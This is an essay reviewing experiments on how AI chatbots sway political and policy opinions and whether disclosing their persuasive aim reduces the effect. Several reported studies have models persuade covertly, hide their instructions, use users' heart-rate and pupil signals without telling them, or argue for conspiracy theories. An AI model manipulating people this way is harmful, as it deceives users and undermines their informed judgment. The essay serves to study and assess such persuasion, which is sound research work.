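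Both sides agree on more than readers would guess from their headlines. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the three-election voter study, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot, but he still expects chatbots to become an increasingly important part of campaigning. Survey experiments give reasonable estimates of how much people's views shift once they start talking to a chatbot, but applying those estimates to every voter would overstate the effect on an electorate.

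The attention problem is smallest for a company whose chatbot people already use every day, and Kalla's experiment comes closest to that case. With 100 million users, a shift of 1 percentage point would be a million people, if the shift is real. But Kalla's chatbot opposed whatever view each person held. A company that wanted to promote one side would have fewer people to win over, since some would already agree with it. It could create more chances to persuade by having the chatbot raise the policy unprompted, but Dana would probably notice if her recipe requests kept leading to discussions of housing.

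## Why would knowing the aim weaken persuasion, and why does some remain?

People who know someone is trying to persuade them tend to think of more objections, which is probably the main reason they change their views less. They don't become much angrier, and they still accept part of what they hear.

Psychologists studied warnings of this kind for decades before chatbots existed. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined 17 experiments that warned some people shortly before a message opposing their views. Warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who received the same message without a warning (95% interval 0.28 to 0.48). In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced persuasion somewhat less, by 0.25 standard deviations.

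### The older explanations

A warning may weaken persuasion by giving people time to prepare objections. In 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo told people the topic and position of a coming message and had them write down their thoughts while they waited. As Wood and Quinn describe the results, people began to argue against the message and defend their own views before they had received it. Afterwards, they were about 0.75 standard deviations further from the message's position than people who had received neither warning nor message.

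Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance starts from a different motive. People want to be free to hold whatever opinion they like, and they resist when someone threatens that freedom. They can restore it by rejecting the message, even if they have no objections to it and know nothing about the topic. If Dana, the renter in the invented housing chat, reads that a chatbot has instructions to change her opinion, that alone could make her resist.

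The two explanations overlap. Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, used reactance theory to predict that a warning would matter more when the topic affected people directly. Warned students produced more counterarguments and fewer favourable thoughts, especially on a topic that affected them. Wood and Quinn calculated that the warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations when the topic was directly relevant and by 0.17 when it was not. Reactance may therefore cause counterarguing, so we can't tell which explanation is right from an increase in objections alone.

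In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) describe how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Customers use this knowledge to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller, which need not mean rejecting either. Someone who recognises a car dealer's "only two left at this price" as a sales tactic may trust the dealer less and still want the car.

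People may also discount what a self-interested source tells them. A psychology text from Lumen Learning gives the example of an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers. Jurors may accept that the witness knows the subject but doubt that the testimony is complete.

### Which reactions appeared with the chatbot?

Each explanation implies something about how people should react once they know a chatbot's aim. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the group that read the instructions differed from the group that saw only the AI label.

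| Explanation | Expected reaction | Difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterarguing | More looking for flaws and thinking of objections | +0.31 |
| Reactance | More anger and irritation | +0.11, not significant |
| Persuasion knowledge | More awareness of a persuasion attempt | +0.49 |
| Lower trust in the source | Less warmth towards the chatbot | −0.22 |
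| Lower trust in the source | Stronger belief that it tried to manipulate | +0.36 |

Persuasion knowledge increased the most, but this is also the least surprising result. The card told people that the chatbot would try to change their opinion, and the questionnaire then asked whether it had tried to influence them. Their answers are good evidence that they took in the card, but weaker evidence of why it reduced persuasion.

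People who read no notice scored about 4.6 out of 7 on this measure, above the midpoint of 4, so many had evidently noticed the persuasion themselves. Yet their views shifted about twice as much as those of people who read the instructions. Noticing that a chatbot favours a policy may weaken persuasion less than learning that someone told it to favour the policy, which methods it was told to use, and that it was told to hide this.

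Reactance has the least support. Average anger was between 1.7 and 1.9 on a 7-point scale in every group. The 95% interval for the difference in anger reaches about 0.23 standard deviations, so a small increase is possible. Paid volunteers may also be slow to get angry with a polite chatbot. But people who openly disagreed in the chat scored 0.63 standard deviations higher on counterarguing than those who did not, and only 0.22 higher on anger.

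Wood and Quinn found little sign of reactance in the older experiments either. If people were defending their freedom, a warning that mentions the intent to persuade should cause more resistance than one that gives only the topic and position. But the two kinds of warning reduced persuasion almost equally, by 0.45 standard deviations for intent alone and 0.42 for topic and position alone. Wood and Quinn caution that the original studies may not have created the conditions that provoke reactance.

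The evidence fits the counterarguing explanation better, but it does not clearly show that people were defending their existing views. If a warning leads people to do that, it should affect opponents of the policy more than supporters, whose views are not being challenged. Opponents argued back more overall, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant sign that disclosure increased counterarguing more among opponents than among supporters. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Supporters who read the instructions may have been questioning the chatbot's reliability, which fits persuasion knowledge better than defending a view.

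Participants trusted the source less, but they may not have trusted AI less in general. Orchinik and Rand's general warning weakened persuasion without significantly lowering trust in generative AI. Orchinik and Rand also cite earlier studies in which people who distrusted AI were harder to persuade. These findings are compatible because general trust is a crude measure. Someone can still trust chatbots with recipes and spreadsheets while becoming more careful about what chatbots write on housing policy.

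Whether people discounted the facts has been tested least. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that people who saw the instructions felt they had learned somewhat less, but nobody asked them about particular claims. Dana could think that the figure on rents is false, or that it is true but the chatbot picked it from many less favourable ones. Researchers could separate these reactions by showing people some of the chatbot's claims afterwards and asking whether each is true and whether equally good facts probably exist on the other side.

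### Why the questionnaires can't establish the cause

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing after people had rated the policy again, so the answers don't establish that the card made people argue back or that arguing back protected their views. Suppose Dana raises her rating by only three points. When the next page asks whether she looked for flaws in the arguments, she may infer from her small change of mind that she did. Her answer would then be a result of her resistance and couldn't be used to explain it.

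Asking earlier would not fully solve the problem, because the question itself might prompt people to look for flaws before they give their final rating. The researchers assigned the card at random but could not do the same with counterarguing, so people who argue back may also differ from others in ways that make them hard to persuade, such as knowing more about housing. The disagreements in the chat messages did come before the final rating, but a person who writes "I doubt that" may already have decided not to change their view. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't prove a causal chain.

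Experiments that interfere with people's thinking provide better evidence. In two 1992 experiments by Chen, Reardon and colleagues, a warning reduced persuasion by about 1.5 standard deviations, an unusually large effect. When participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the warning no longer had a clear effect. Romero and colleagues found the same pattern in 1996, with distraction shrinking a reduction of 0.69 to roughly zero. Combining the three experiments, Wood and Quinn estimate that distracted people who had read a warning were 0.20 standard deviations more persuaded than unwarned people, with an interval from 0.11 less to 0.50 more.

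This suggests that a warning works only if people have a chance to think about it. They may need the time to come up with counterarguments, but the task may also have made them forget the warning. Nobody seems to have tried this with a chatbot, although it would be easy to put a few arithmetic problems between the card and the chat. If the older result holds for chatbots, a notice that people read while busy with something else will protect them less than a card that stays on the screen for ten seconds, followed by banners throughout the conversation.

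### Agreeing before the message arrives

A warning can also move people towards the persuader's position for a few minutes. Wood and Quinn separately analysed 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message. On average, warned people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear (95% interval 0.28 to 0.46).

William McGuire and Susan Millman suggested in 1965 that people agree in advance to protect their self-esteem, because someone who expects to lose an argument can then avoid feeling gullible. The results fit this idea quite well. People moved toward the coming message by 0.71 when they expected to hear from an expert and hardly at all when they expected to hear from a peer, although only three studies used peers. When the experimenters announced that the message was cancelled, the difference between warned and unwarned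 people almost disappeared (0.08). People still agreed early when they were distracted, so early agreement seems to involve little thought. But when the topic affected people directly, they moved away from the coming message by 0.31.

The card in the chatbot experiment told people to expect facts, evidence and expert opinions, so some may have become more favourable to the policy before the chatbot wrote anything. The researchers would have missed this shift because they measured attitudes only before the card and after the chat. It probably did not affect their main result, since early agreement made no difference to attitudes after the message in McGuire and Millman's study. But a regulator who tested a notice by asking people's views immediately after they read it could wrongly conclude that the notice had backfired.

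### Why some persuasion survives

In seven studies, Wood and Quinn could compare people who received both a warning and a message with people who received neither. The warned group was 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position, so the message usually kept some of its effect. The interval is 0.06 to 0.37 for these particular studies, but it widens to include zero when the result is generalised to other studies like them.

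Five experiments appear in both comparisons, which allows a rough estimate of the share of persuasion that survived a warning. It was about 60% in Fukada's 1986 experiment, 65% in Hass and Grady's from 1975 and 30% in Romero and colleagues'. In Dean and colleagues' experiment, warned people ended up further from the message's position than people who had never received the message. In Hollander's, the warning seemed to make the message more persuasive. These experiments were small, but their results make it hard to believe that a warning always removes the same share of persuasion. The roughly 50% that survived in the chatbot experiment is well within their range.

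Some persuasion remains partly because distrust can lead people to check a message instead of rejecting it. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) write that people who doubt a message's validity need to assess it carefully before they accept it. If Dana examines the figures on rents and finds nothing wrong with them, she has a reason to support the flats whatever the chatbot's motive. If her main worry is that builders would demolish her own street, a map from the chatbot showing that her street lies outside the area could settle the matter for her, almost regardless of the chatbot's instructions.

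Petty and colleagues add that people find sources more trustworthy when they do the opposite of what is expected, and then examine their messages less closely. A chatbot that has to disclose its aim might therefore lose less of its persuasive effect if it conceded some points to the other side. Dana expects it to praise the flats, so it might win back some of her trust by admitting that parking will get worse. The instructions in the chatbot experiment did not ask for such concessions.

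A less reassuring explanation is that people can't fully correct for a one-sided selection of facts, even when they know about it. Dana can check only the facts she receives, so she may know that the chatbot is withholding something and still have no specific objection to weigh against the figures on rents.

### How much should a listener discount selected facts?

An example with invented numbers shows how a careful listener could correct for selection. Dana starts out thinking the flats are equally likely to be good or bad for the city. Each fact about them is either favourable or unfavourable, with a 70% chance of being favourable if the flats are good and a 40% chance if they are bad. The chatbot gives her three facts, all true and favourable.

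If Dana thinks the chatbot picked its facts at random, each fact is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely when the flats are good as when they are bad. By Bayes' rule, each fact multiplies her odds by 1.75. Three facts raise her odds from 1 to 1.75³, or about 5.4, and her belief that the flats are good rises from 50% to 84%.

Now suppose she knows that the chatbot searches through *n* facts and will show her three favourable ones if it can find them. She has learned only that it found at least three. If *p* is the chance that a fact is favourable, the probability of this is

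1 − (1−*p*)ⁿ − *np*(1−*p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − [*n*(*n*−1)/2]*p*²(1−*p*)ⁿ⁻².

She calculates this for *p* = 0.7 and for *p* = 0.4, and multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two results.

| Facts the chatbot could choose from | Chance of finding three if the flats are good | Chance if they are bad | Ratio | Dana's belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 34% | 6% | 5.4 | 84% |
| 4 | 65% | 18% | 3.6 | 78% |
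| 6 | 93% | 46% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 83% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 99.6% | 1.004 | 50% |

If the chatbot had only three facts to choose from, it couldn't be selective, and Dana can believe it as she would a neutral source. If it had six, each fact it gives her is weaker evidence, as if it multiplied her odds by 1.27 instead of 1.75, but she should still change her mind. If it had twenty, she learns almost nothing, because it could find three good points for almost any policy.

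Knowing the aim can even turn a favourable message into evidence against the policy. If a chatbot had ten facts to choose from and offered Dana only two, she should conclude that it couldn't find a third that favoured the flats. That would be very unlikely if the flats were good, so her belief that they are good should fall to about 1%.

When the chatbot has six facts to choose from, knowing about the selection cuts the rise in Dana's belief from 34 points to 17. This happens to match the halving in the chatbot experiment, but a language model can draw on far more than six facts about housing. With that many to choose from, the same calculation implies that participants who knew the aim should have moved very little, which suggests that they corrected too little.

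The example leaves out several considerations that count against it. Real facts differ in strength, and Dana can learn more from an unusually strong one than that the chatbot found something to say. Many people who read no notice also suspected persuasion, so they may already have discounted what they read. A rating of support for a policy is also not a probability. In a better test, researchers would tell everyone how the chatbot chose its facts, then have it give some people three random facts from a list of ten and others the three most favourable. People who correct well for selection should change their views less when the facts were chosen as the most favourable, even if the random draw happens to produce the same three.

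### When disclosure changes opinions of the chatbot only

Disclosure may lower people's opinion of a persuader without protecting their views. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participants had chosen from a list. In two conversations, the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer their state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither.

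Participants did not know about the sensing during the first two conversations. On a 7-point scale, they rated the chatbot 3.75 for persuasiveness when it was using the signals and 2.33 when it wasn't. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot had access to these measurements. After that, the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points, and ratings fell overall. But participants' views still moved towards the chatbot's side about as much as before, with no detectable difference between the two halves of the session (p = .99).

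The main weakness of the design is that disclosure always came halfway through. Anything else that changed between the first two conversations and the last two, such as tiredness or boredom with the headset, could also have lowered the ratings. Wei and colleagues tried to account for this by estimating a steady trend across the session, and report a drop of 1.57 points at disclosure. The average ratings fell by only about one point, from 3.0 to 2.0. The estimated drop is larger because they assumed that a slight upward trend would otherwise have continued, but that trend was not statistically significant.

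The result for attitudes is also less certain than p = .99 may suggest. Sensing moved attitudes by an estimated 0.57 points, with an interval of about half a point either way. If the comparison between the two halves was similarly precise, the study could have missed a reduction from disclosure nearly as large as the increase from sensing.

The disclosure also differed from the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment in that it told participants what the chatbot could observe about them. The chatbot's aim was already fairly obvious, because it took the opposite side every time they stated an opinion. One participant knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Someone in that position can resent being observed and think less of the chatbot, but has no better idea of which arguments to doubt.

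## Do the measured shifts show that people changed their minds?

Some people in these experiments probably did change their minds, because part of the shift remains when researchers ask again weeks later in what looks like an unrelated survey. The effect of disclosure is less certain because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked for opinions right after the chat, when people who had read the chatbot's instructions may have wanted to seem hard to persuade.

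### What each outcome records

| Outcome | A person counts as persuaded if they | How this can happen without a change of mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice under assigned values | Pick the persuader's proposal | They follow the rules of the game, or break a tie |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | Give a second rating closer to the persuader's side | They answer loosely, or want to please |
| Crossing the midpoint | End on the other side of neutral | They were almost neutral to begin with |
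| Petition signature | Sign | They already agreed and only needed asking |
| Donation | Give money to the persuader's cause | They like the organisation, or feel generous |

The number of people who cross the midpoint depends heavily on where they start, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as crossing and a much larger move from 10 to 45 doesn't. If most people in Kalla's field experiment had started far from neutral, the overt conversation could have moved their attitudes by the same amount while changing many fewer answers to the yes-or-no question.

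A role-player's choice is the weakest evidence of a changed belief. Suppose Moore and colleagues tell a vegetarian to play someone who likes student choice and doesn't care about animal welfare. If o3 convinces her that keeping meat on the school menu gives students the most choice, she should pick that proposal, and the one-dollar bonus rewards her for it. She has learned something about the proposals, but nobody has asked what she herself thinks about school lunches. The exclusions also removed many targets who may have been following their own opinions.

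Playing a part might still change someone's own view, but a study has to measure that view to detect the change. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, offered people a dollar for moving a stranger towards the middle position on immigration, and recorded the persuaders' own opinions before and after. The 275 persuaders ended 0.12 points closer to the middle of a 7-point scale. Arguing for moderation may have caused this shift, but the study had no comparison group for the persuaders, and people's ratings can drift towards the middle without it.

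### What a before-and-after shift leaves out

People don't always give the same rating, even when their opinion hasn't changed. In an invented example, 200 people have a settled view of 30 on some policy and another 200 have a settled view of 50. Each day, each person is equally likely to answer 10 points too high or 10 points too low. On the first day, about 100 people will answer 20, about 200 will answer 40 and about 100 will answer 60.

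Everyone who answered 20 has a settled view of 30 and happened to answer low. If researchers ask them again, about half will say 20 and half will say 40, so their average will rise by 10 points even without a conversation. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a researcher randomly divides the people who answered 20 into three groups. Suppose also that a persuasive chatbot moves their real opinions by 12 points if they don't know its aim, and by 6 if they do.

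| Group | First rating | Drift | Real persuasion | Second rating | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat about cats | 20 | +10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Persuasive chat, aim hidden | 20 | +10 | +12 | 42 | 22 |
| Persuasive chat, aim revealed | 20 | +10 | +6 | 36 | 16 |

The 22-point shift is nearly twice the real effect of the conversation, which is the difference between the second ratings of the hidden-aim group and the cat group, 42 − 30 = 12 points. The researcher can measure the effect of disclosure without the cat group, because drift is the same in both persuasive groups, so the effect is 42 − 36 = 6 points. But without the cat group, the researcher would calculate that disclosure removed 6/22, or 27%, of the persuasion, when it removed 6/12, or half.

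Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 6.8-point difference is between randomly assigned groups, so drift doesn't explain it. Drift probably adds little to their average shifts either. Their chatbot argued for the assigned policy whatever people thought of it, so low starters who drifted up would largely offset high starters who drifted down. But drift does complicate comparisons between low and high starters. In the researchers' statistical model, someone in the no-notice group who started at 20 ended at about 42 on average, and someone who started at 80 ended at about 84. The first shift is nearly six times as large, but opponents also had more room to move and were more likely to drift upwards, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more persuasive the chatbot was with them.

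Drift matters more when a chatbot argues against people's starting positions, as Orchinik and Rand's usually did. Walter's immigration experiment has a similar problem. It compared a chatbot, human persuaders and a written text, all arguing for the middle of the scale, and excluded everyone who began there. Some people who began one step away would probably have chosen the middle the second time anyway. We can't tell how many, because the experiment had no comparison group that received no arguments.

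A sample's average rating may change very little when people answer twice. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis by Sheen (2025), a comparison group only wrote a paragraph about whether people should be allowed to sell their kidneys, and its average rating hardly changed. Individual ratings may still have drifted, since upward and downward movements cancel out when a group includes people from the whole scale.

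### Do people report what they think?

Random assignment lets researchers conclude that disclosure changed people's ratings, but not that the ratings match their opinions. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect.

In the invented example, suppose people who don't know the chatbot's aim add 2 points to please it, and people who do know take off 2 points to show their independence. The second ratings become 44 and 34. The gap grows from 6 points to 10, although the two groups' real opinions still differ by only 6.

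The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card told people that the chatbot's goal was to make them support the policy. Some participants might have taken this as the result the researchers wanted and raised their ratings to help. If many did, the true effect of disclosure would be larger than 6.8 points.

Walter gives several reasons to think that demand effects don't explain the results of an earlier experiment, in which a chatbot argued for a middle position on American support for Ukraine. The chatbot's effect was 0.42 standard deviations, while de Quidt and colleagues, whom Walter cites, put the average demand effect in economic experiments at about 0.13. Walter also argues that participants had no obvious "right" answer, since they could think well of themselves either for changing their minds or for standing firm.

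These arguments are weaker for disclosure. A card that reads "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" makes keeping one's opinion the more flattering response. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's effect was also smaller, at 0.25 standard deviations. A disclosure experiment can contain a demand effect in each group. In the worst case, two average-sized effects in opposite directions would add up to 0.26, so the size of the result can't rule out a demand effect.

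### Outcomes that are harder to fake

Participants have much less reason to please or resist a chatbot when the follow-up is disguised. For the Ukraine experiment, Walter recruited 811 Americans in December 2024, none of whom had chosen the middle option of keeping support at its current level. GPT-4o spent up to six minutes trying to persuade some of them to choose that option. The others discussed the same subject with a version of GPT-4o that did not try to change their opinion.

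About a month later, Walter invited everyone to another survey, using a different researcher name, a new design and extra questions to make it seem unrelated. Of the original participants, 70% took part, and those who had talked with the persuasive chatbot were still significantly closer to the middle. People who don't connect a survey with an earlier chat have little reason to answer just to please the chatbot, so this is good evidence that part of the shift was real.

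The comparison chatbot was not entirely neutral, because Walter instructed it to make people leave "with stronger confidence in their chosen stance". This might have hardened some opinions and exaggerated the difference between the groups, but it probably explains little of the result. Immediately after the chat, 84% of the comparison group gave the same answer as before, and only 7% had moved away from the middle. Among those who talked with the persuasive chatbot, 33% had moved towards the middle, compared with 9% of the comparison group.

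Researchers can also attach money to an answer, as Orchinik and Rand did with the $100 donation in their housing experiment. But they report the warning's effect only on an average in which the donation counts for one-fifth. The 1.81-point reduction could therefore come entirely from the warning changing the donation choice of about 9 in 100 people, or entirely from it changing each rating by about 2.3 points.

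Among the disclosure experiments, the one by Salvi and colleagues comes closest to measuring behaviour, because participants expected to receive the book they chose. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference in that experiment.

People may also give a rating that they would not defend in public. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The model could substantially raise or lower their belief. Its arguments against the theory also had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, but its arguments for the theory had little. Participants whose belief rose may have held it only tentatively, or they may have believed it but not wanted to spread it.

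### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports a much larger test of behaviour, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments. The researchers told models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to sign a real petition, for example one against facial recognition, without revealing that they were trying to persuade. The comparison group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling.

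To sign, participants had to give their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The table shows how much the persuasive conversations added.

| Outcome | September 2025 (8,000 responses) | March 2026 (9,950 responses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
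| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation instead of an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | – |
| Clicks to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 clicks | – |

People were less willing to give up their own money than to sign a petition. They could donate from bonuses of between 50 pence and £4, and the average donation rose by only 8 pence. The effect on clicking was not statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

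A signature can also reflect a wish to please, since the chatbot asking for it was part of a paid study. But giving a real name and email address to a campaign is a bigger commitment than moving a slider. Walter found no significant effect on behaviour in the Ukraine experiment, where people could click through to a news article or copy a message to their representative in Congress. Very few people did either, so that experiment could easily have missed an effect.

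In March 2026, average support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Exploratory analyses found that signing increased mostly among people who already supported the petition, many of whom apparently needed encouragement to sign more than they needed persuading. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not already supported it.

The researchers also tested whether the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither differs significantly from zero. These figures compare versions of the chatbot, not people, so people whose attitudes changed may still have been more likely to sign. The estimates are also imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. The 95% intervals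 run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second.

The results for particular strategies are more convincing. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the least effective way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to sign, and 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine every strategy.

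This limits what experiments on attitudes can show about disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot persuaded with information, and their card made people look harder for flaws in its arguments. This scrutiny may do little to stop someone who already agrees and is only asked to sign. The request also makes the chatbot's aim fairly obvious, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research suggesting that disclosure adds little when people can already see the intent.

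Disclosure could also reduce signatures more than it reduces support. People who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign's methods, and signing a petition means giving that campaign an email address. No experiment seems to have randomly varied whether people learn a chatbot's aim and then counted signatures, so we can't assume that disclosure would also halve a chatbot's effect on what people do.

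### How long do the shifts last?

| Study | Time since the conversation | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect |
| Walter, Ukraine experiment | 29 days on average | A statistically significant effect |
| Chen and colleagues, immigrant tuition | Five weeks | 57% of the effect |
| Sheen, kidney sales | One week | A significant difference from the comparison group |
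| Sheen, kidney sales | Seven and eighteen weeks | No significant difference |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | 15% of AI's effect |

In the two studies that reported results after about a month, roughly half of the effect remained. Much less remained after five months or more. The studies used different models, topics and measures, so the figures don't show a single rate of decline.

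Sheen reports lasting change after eighteen weeks, but the evidence for it is weak. On a 9-point scale, the average rating of people who had talked with GPT-3.5 was 0.32 points higher than at the start, a statistically significant rise. But the comparison group's average had fallen by 0.04 points, and the 0.36-point difference between the groups was not significant (p = .15). Only about 350 of the original 632 people remained, so the study could also have missed a real effect.

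A measured shift can shrink because people are corrected, as well as because they forget. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the belief their model had created. A debriefing may have a similar effect, so a study that debriefs people before a follow-up may underestimate how long persuasion lasts when people are not told the aim.

Chen and colleagues' five-week follow-up covered only identity disclosure. Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Orchinik and Rand report a follow-up for intent disclosure, so it is unclear whether a warning's protection lasts as long as the persuasion. People may forget the warning sooner than the facts they heard, and someone who resisted at first could then move towards the chatbot's position, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. But people may also remember their own objections better than the chatbot's figures,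 in which case the protection would last.

In a follow-up a month later, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would have been comparing people who learned the chatbot's aim before the chat with people who learned it shortly afterwards, because their debriefing disclosed it to everyone. To keep the aim hidden from one group, researchers would have to postpone the debriefing until after the follow-up, leaving that group unaware for weeks that a chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. An ethics committee might allow this in a study about a minor planning rule, but probably not in one about an election.
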